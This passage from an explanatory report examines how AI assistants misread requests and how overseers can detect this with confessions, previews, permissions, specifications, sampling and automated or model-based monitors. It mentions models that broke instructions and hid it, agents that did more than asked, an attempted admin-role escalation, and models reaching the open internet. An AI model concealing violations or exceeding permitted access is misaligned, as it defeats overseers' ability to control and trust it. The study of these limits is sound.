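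There is some evidence that a readable plan helps when somebody checks it. In Gathani and colleagues' what-if experiment, reviewers could see the intended analysis and helped the models correct many of their specifications. Mehta's coding agents did barely any better when they stated their interpretation of a bug but nobody read it.

### Reports after the work

An assistant can also report afterwards on whether it did what the user asked. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a separate report, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed them, and mentions any ambiguities. During training, the confession is rewarded only for honesty, and admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. This is meant to make an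 honest report easier to produce than a cover-up.

On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure is a share of all cases, so it depends partly on how often the model broke its instructions. The model would have failed to admit about 9% of its violations if it broke its instructions in half of the cases, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

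This is encouraging for cases where a model knowingly takes a shortcut, but less so for misreadings. An assistant that thinks "turnover" includes retirements would list counting them as part of the task and truthfully report that it had done so. The manager might still spot the mistake, since a definition is easier to notice in a list of instructions than on page 8 of a report. The confession would then work as a late read-back that could keep her from using the wrong figure, but it would come too late if the assistant had already emailed the report to the board.

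### What developers tell their models

OpenAI tells its models to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, which is essentially the ask-or-act rule in words. They should first look for the answer in the context, files or the web. The guidance includes worked examples:

| Request | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Help with a Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories |
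| The roster of "the giants" | Ask which team, unless earlier conversations make it clear |
| Translate code to JavaScript and output only code | Translate it without asking where it will run |
| Delete old promotional emails | Suggest archiving them instead, so that the user can recover them |

The recommended translation begins with a comment that the code is meant for Node.js, a common environment for running JavaScript. This is a neat way to state an assumption when the required format doesn't allow a question. The advice about the Giants is more debatable, because a fan of the New York team would immediately notice the mistake in an answer headed "San Francisco Giants", and a wrong guess would be little more trouble than the question.

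In this guidance from OpenAI, the advice on asking questions is a default that the context can override. The rules on staying within an agreed scope and limiting side effects have the highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users can override them. For example, a developer can tell a model to stop asking trivial questions, but can't give it permission to be careless about deleting files. An agent must get approval before going beyond the agreed scope, even when the extra step seems to be in the user's interest.

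Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models, relies more on general judgment. It says that helpfulness should reflect people's deeper interests and intentions, not "naive instruction-following", and that Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who wants help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want Claude to change its argument. When a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask what the person means.

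The constitution justifies this preference by saying that rules often fail to anticipate every situation. It also acknowledges that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate, and that firm rules make more sense when errors are severe. The two approaches may differ little in practice, because OpenAI's guidance also leaves most decisions to the model's judgment. But its specific examples make it easier to test, since a researcher can check whether a model asks which Giants the user means more easily than whether it showed good judgment.

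Both approaches depend on the model recognising that it may have misunderstood, which Flash-Lite rarely did even under a strict instruction. The documents also describe intended behaviour, and both companies say that their models don't always behave as described.

### The cost of too many questions

People use assistants to save time, however, so a user who has to explain every detail might prefer an occasional mistake. OpenAI warns its models against trivial questions for this reason. The delay a question causes also depends on whether the user is there to answer it. A user who is watching may answer in five seconds, but if she has gone to lunch, an agent that stops after two minutes could waste the next hour. The agent can reduce this delay by asking early and continuing with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

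Asking too many questions can also make each one less useful. OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. That would lower *s*, the share of misreadings that a question prevents. If a misreading does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary question, asking is worthwhile above a 2% risk of misreading when the user always catches the mistake, but only above 20% when she catches a tenth of them. At a 10% risk, the question is then no longer worth asking, although it would be if she still read it carefully.

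Claude Code's users approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which is some evidence against fatigue as the explanation. Anthropic thinks they had switched to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

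Asking a question with specific alternatives can also help. A user can answer "May I continue?" with a reflexive yes, but "Sam Jones or Sam Patel?" requires her to choose. The alternatives also show her what the assistant is unsure about.

Another option is for agents to ask only before actions that they can't undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions taken by agents using its models through its programming interface appear to be irreversible. That would mean about one question for every 125 actions, which many users would probably tolerate. However, Claude classified these actions from limited context, and an agent can be wrong about what it can undo. This policy would also miss misreadings that cause harm later. The turnover report, for example, might involve no irreversible action until the manager makes a decision based on the 14%.

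## What can overseers check without relying on the model's word?

Overseers can put ordinary software between a model and the things it can change. This software follows fixed rules, so it works the same way regardless of the model's confidence. For example, a program can hold every deletion for 48 hours, whether or not the agent identifies it as important.

### Which safeguards stop a misreading?

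In the earlier example, a user asks an agent to delete last quarter's draft invoices. She means August to October, but the agent is about to delete July to September.

| Safeguard | What happens to the wrong deletion |
|---|---|
| Narrow permissions: the agent can delete drafts but not issued invoices | It goes ahead, because July's invoices are drafts |
| Preview: a program lists the files and waits for approval | The user can stop it if she notices the July dates |
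| Dry run: the command runs on a copy first | She can stop it if she sees that October's drafts are still there |
| Test written by someone else: the accountant specifies which drafts should remain | The test fails on the copy, and the deletion doesn't run |
| Delayed deletion | It goes ahead, but she can cancel it until the delay ends |
| Backup the agent can't reach | It goes ahead, but she can restore July's drafts |

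The preview, the dry run and the accountant's test can stop this misreading, but only because a person supplies the right meaning. A preview is more reliable than the model's own read-back because the program builds the preview from the command itself. July would appear in the list even if the agent had described the files as "last quarter's drafts".

Delayed deletion and backups only limit the damage, and the user still has to notice the mistake. They are worth having anyway, since they also protect her from carelessly written scripts and her own mistakes.

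Permissions stop a misreading only if it leads the agent to try something it isn't permitted to do. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies part of the difficulty, which is that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. A command to delete a July draft, for example, doesn't show which quarter the user meant.

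Permissions can still limit the harm. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic explains that credentials that never enter an agent's *sandbox* (the isolated area where it runs) can't leak from it, whatever the cause of the failure. The same boundary would also limit the harm from a misreading that nobody had anticipated.

Many approval prompts don't show users clearly what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` is approving whatever that script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that previews of changes and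 summaries of plans give users the most information, but that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line.

### When the misreading is in the specification

The accountant's test worked because she knew which quarter the user meant. If she had also assumed the calendar quarter, the wrong deletion would have passed the test. A test can only check a result against what somebody wrote down, and a mathematical proof that a program is correct has the same limit.

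Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates" to explain the problem. It has two reasonable readings:

| Reading | Result for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | Result for [1, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one copy of each number | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3] |
| Keep only numbers that appear once | [1, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3] |

A test that uses only the second list passes under either reading. A formal specification can cover every list. For the second reading, it would require the result to contain every number that appears exactly once in the original, and no others. A program called a verifier can then try to prove that the code always meets this requirement.

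Suppose the user wants the second reading, but a model writes both the code and the specification for the first. The verifier can prove that the code meets the specification for every possible list, but the user still gets the wrong numbers. As Lahiri puts it, there is no "oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

Software can detect some bad specifications. Lahiri calls a specification *sound* if it accepts correct results and *complete* if it rejects incorrect ones. His example is a specification GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It requires every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts the right answer, [2, 3], so it passes that test of soundness. But if a program changes the answer to [2] or to an empty list, the specification accepts that too, because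 it doesn't require the result to include *all* the shared elements.

This method needs someone to choose examples of right answers. It can expose a loose specification, but a precise specification based on a misreading of the request will pass if the examples are based on the same misreading.

Lahiri and his colleagues built a system called TiCoder that gets the examples from the user. It works in four steps:

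1. A language model writes several candidate programs for the request.
2. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs.
3. It shows the user an input with one possible output and asks whether that output is right.
4. It removes the candidates that conflict with the answer.

For example, the system might ask the user whether the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] are [2, 2]. A user who says no rules out programs that keep repeats, without having to read any code.

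In an experiment with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder, and they found the work less mentally demanding. The gain is large, but the experiment was small and used short, self-contained functions. TiCoder asks the user only about cases where its candidate programs disagree. If every candidate keeps one copy of each number, it won't ask about duplicates, even though that shared choice may be wrong. Coding agents often produce matching wrong patches.

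Lahiri also cites an experiment in which model-written conditions on a program's output caught one in eight real bugs from large Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. The conditions therefore seem worth adding, but they would have left most of the bugs undetected.

### Why completion and satisfaction are poor monitors

Most operators don't have a specification for each task, so they may track how many tasks the assistant completes and whether users are satisfied. In the notation used for the pizza orders, where *A* is the share of requests with correct output and *S* the silent error rate, the completion rate is

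completion = *A* + *S*

The completion rate counts a silent error as a success and a clarifying question as a failure. Suppose an assistant asks a clarifying question on 50 of every 1,000 requests, and its developer makes it guess instead. If half of the guesses are wrong, the completion rate rises by 5 percentage points and the silent error rate rises by 2.5. In Mehta's experiment, GPT-5 had a perfect completion rate, although more than half of its patches failed.

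Satisfaction ratings can't reflect a misreading the user hasn't noticed, and in Potts and Sudhof's logs most failures drew no objection. The manager who receives a turnover figure of 14% may give the report five stars because it arrived quickly and reads well. Ratings are still useful for problems users can see, such as slowness or an irritating tone. An operator could learn more about misreadings by asking the manager a month later whether she had to correct the figure.

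### What 300 clean checks can establish

An overseer can estimate the rate of misreadings by drawing a random sample of finished tasks and checking what each person wanted. Suppose she checks 300 tasks carefully and finds no misreadings. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, she can't rule out rates up to about 1%. If the assistant does 10,000 tasks a day, that allows as many as 100 misreadings a day, although the real number could be zero.

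For a sample with no misreadings, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks checked:

| Tasks checked, no misreadings found | Highest plausible rate | Misreadings a day in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | up to 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 1 |

If each check takes 15 minutes, the first row needs 75 hours of work and the last needs 7,500.

These limits assume that the overseer catches every misreading in her sample. If she catches only half, the limit after 300 clean checks is about 2%, or 200 misreadings a day. She may well miss some, because she can misread a request the same way the assistant did. It would be safer to ask the person who made the request about specific choices, such as whether the figure should include retirements.

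She could also check every task in which a misreading would be especially harmful, such as a large payment. She would still need the random sample, because she couldn't estimate the overall rate of misreadings from risky tasks alone.

Searching every transcript takes a lot of work, even when the target is clear. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review while looking for models that had reached the open internet, yet it didn't find an incident from January until August. Misread requests may be harder to find than unauthorised connections, which leave a technical trace, because the only evidence may be a transcript in which everything seems to go well.

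### Why people approve nearly everything

Alternatively, a person can approve each action before it happens. This becomes less effective with *approval fatigue*, when people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

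The company also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, without putting anything at real risk. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but it can't be the main cause of the misses, because testers missed 83% of the commands even early on. One possibility is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without weighing other evidence. Another is that the testers had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Anthropic was also comparing manual approval with its own product, and had a commercial reason to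 prefer fewer interruptions.

More prompts can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two guards for a coding agent, one that asks the user five times and one that asks hundreds of times. The first may be safer because the user still reads its prompts. If a user rejects 17% of dangerous commands when prompts are rare and 5% when they are constant, as the testers' results suggest, a guard that asks about more than 29% (5/17) of dangerous commands while keeping prompts rare will stop more of them than one that asks about them all and prompts constantly.

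Asking people to approve a plan, which is more informative than a single action, may also help. Anthropic's users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of them may just have changed their minds, but the difference suggests that people do consider a plan. The wording of a request could matter too. The prompts in an experiment from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) described each action without recommending approval.

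Even attentive people couldn't review everything at the scale some companies have reached. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives figures that Anthropic published in September 2026. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. At five seconds each, reviewing a billion decisions would take about 1.4 million hours, a full month's work for nearly 9,000 people.

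Anthropic uses automated monitors. One screens every action before it runs, and it blocked about 1 in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. Another examines transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 of those reach a person, but they are the highest-priority cases, so they aren't a random sample. The low blocking rate doesn't show how many requests were misread either, because a monitor looking for dangerous actions is unlikely to stop a report that counts the wrong employees.

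### How much does review by another model help?

Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands that the testers saw, far more than the testers did. The testers caught only six commands that it missed, so adding their decisions would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053.

Automated review also seems to help with code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* mentions an analysis in which automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

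Some of what these checks catch resembles a misreading. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the check blocked it. The mismatch was visible because the request contained the words "read-only". A checker can't find a similar mismatch in "last quarter". Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that its check may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

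Adding reviewing models helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

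The researchers convert this correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3 / 2.12). A majority vote of three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single judge. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, the judges averaged 71% and their majority vote scored 68%.

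Models from different companies may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier models from the same company and those from different ones. Adding five weaker open models raised the effective number of judges, but the larger group was slightly less accurate than the best three. Using a different kind of judge may not ensure independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised scoring models and found that both were wrong in the same places.

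None of these experiments tested misread requests. The problem could be worse there, because a reviewer that sees only the request and the result has to interpret the same ambiguous words as the agent. A reviewer might do better with other information, such as the fact that the company's financial year starts in February, which would give it a reason to question a deletion that starts with July.

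### Will better assistants make misreadings rarer or harder to find?

More capable assistants could misread people less often because they are better at working out what people want. Two results offer some direct evidence for this, though neither isolates misreadings. OpenAI's newer models noticed more of the flawed database questions in Lin and colleagues' test than its older ones did, and newer models failed less often on Potts and Sudhof's old WildChat requests.

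Less hopefully, the remaining misreadings may be harder to find. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. It warns that models' blind spots are becoming harder to detect as people rely more on AI for oversight. This claim about detection is more of an inference than the measured similarity, though the high correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 supports it.

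Both expectations could be right. These invented figures show what that might look like:

| | Older assistant | Newer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a day | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share misread | 5% | 1% |
| Misreadings a day | 50 | 100 |
| Share that someone catches | 80% | 40% |
| Missed misreadings a day | 10 | 60 |
| Missed per 1,000 tasks | 10 | 6 |

A user is better off giving any one task to the newer assistant. But the overseer faces six times as many unnoticed misreadings, and they are harder to find by sampling because they make up a smaller share of the tasks.

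To find out which way real assistants are moving, researchers would have to audit successive models on the same kinds of request. For each model, they would record how many requests it misread and how many of those misreadings the usual checks had already caught. The studies above measure accuracy or shared errors, so they provide at most half of this information.

The harm from each misreading that overseers miss may also grow. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that better training and safeguards have made failures steadily less likely, but that the damage a failure could do increases as agents gain abilities and access. The company's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to allow a year earlier.
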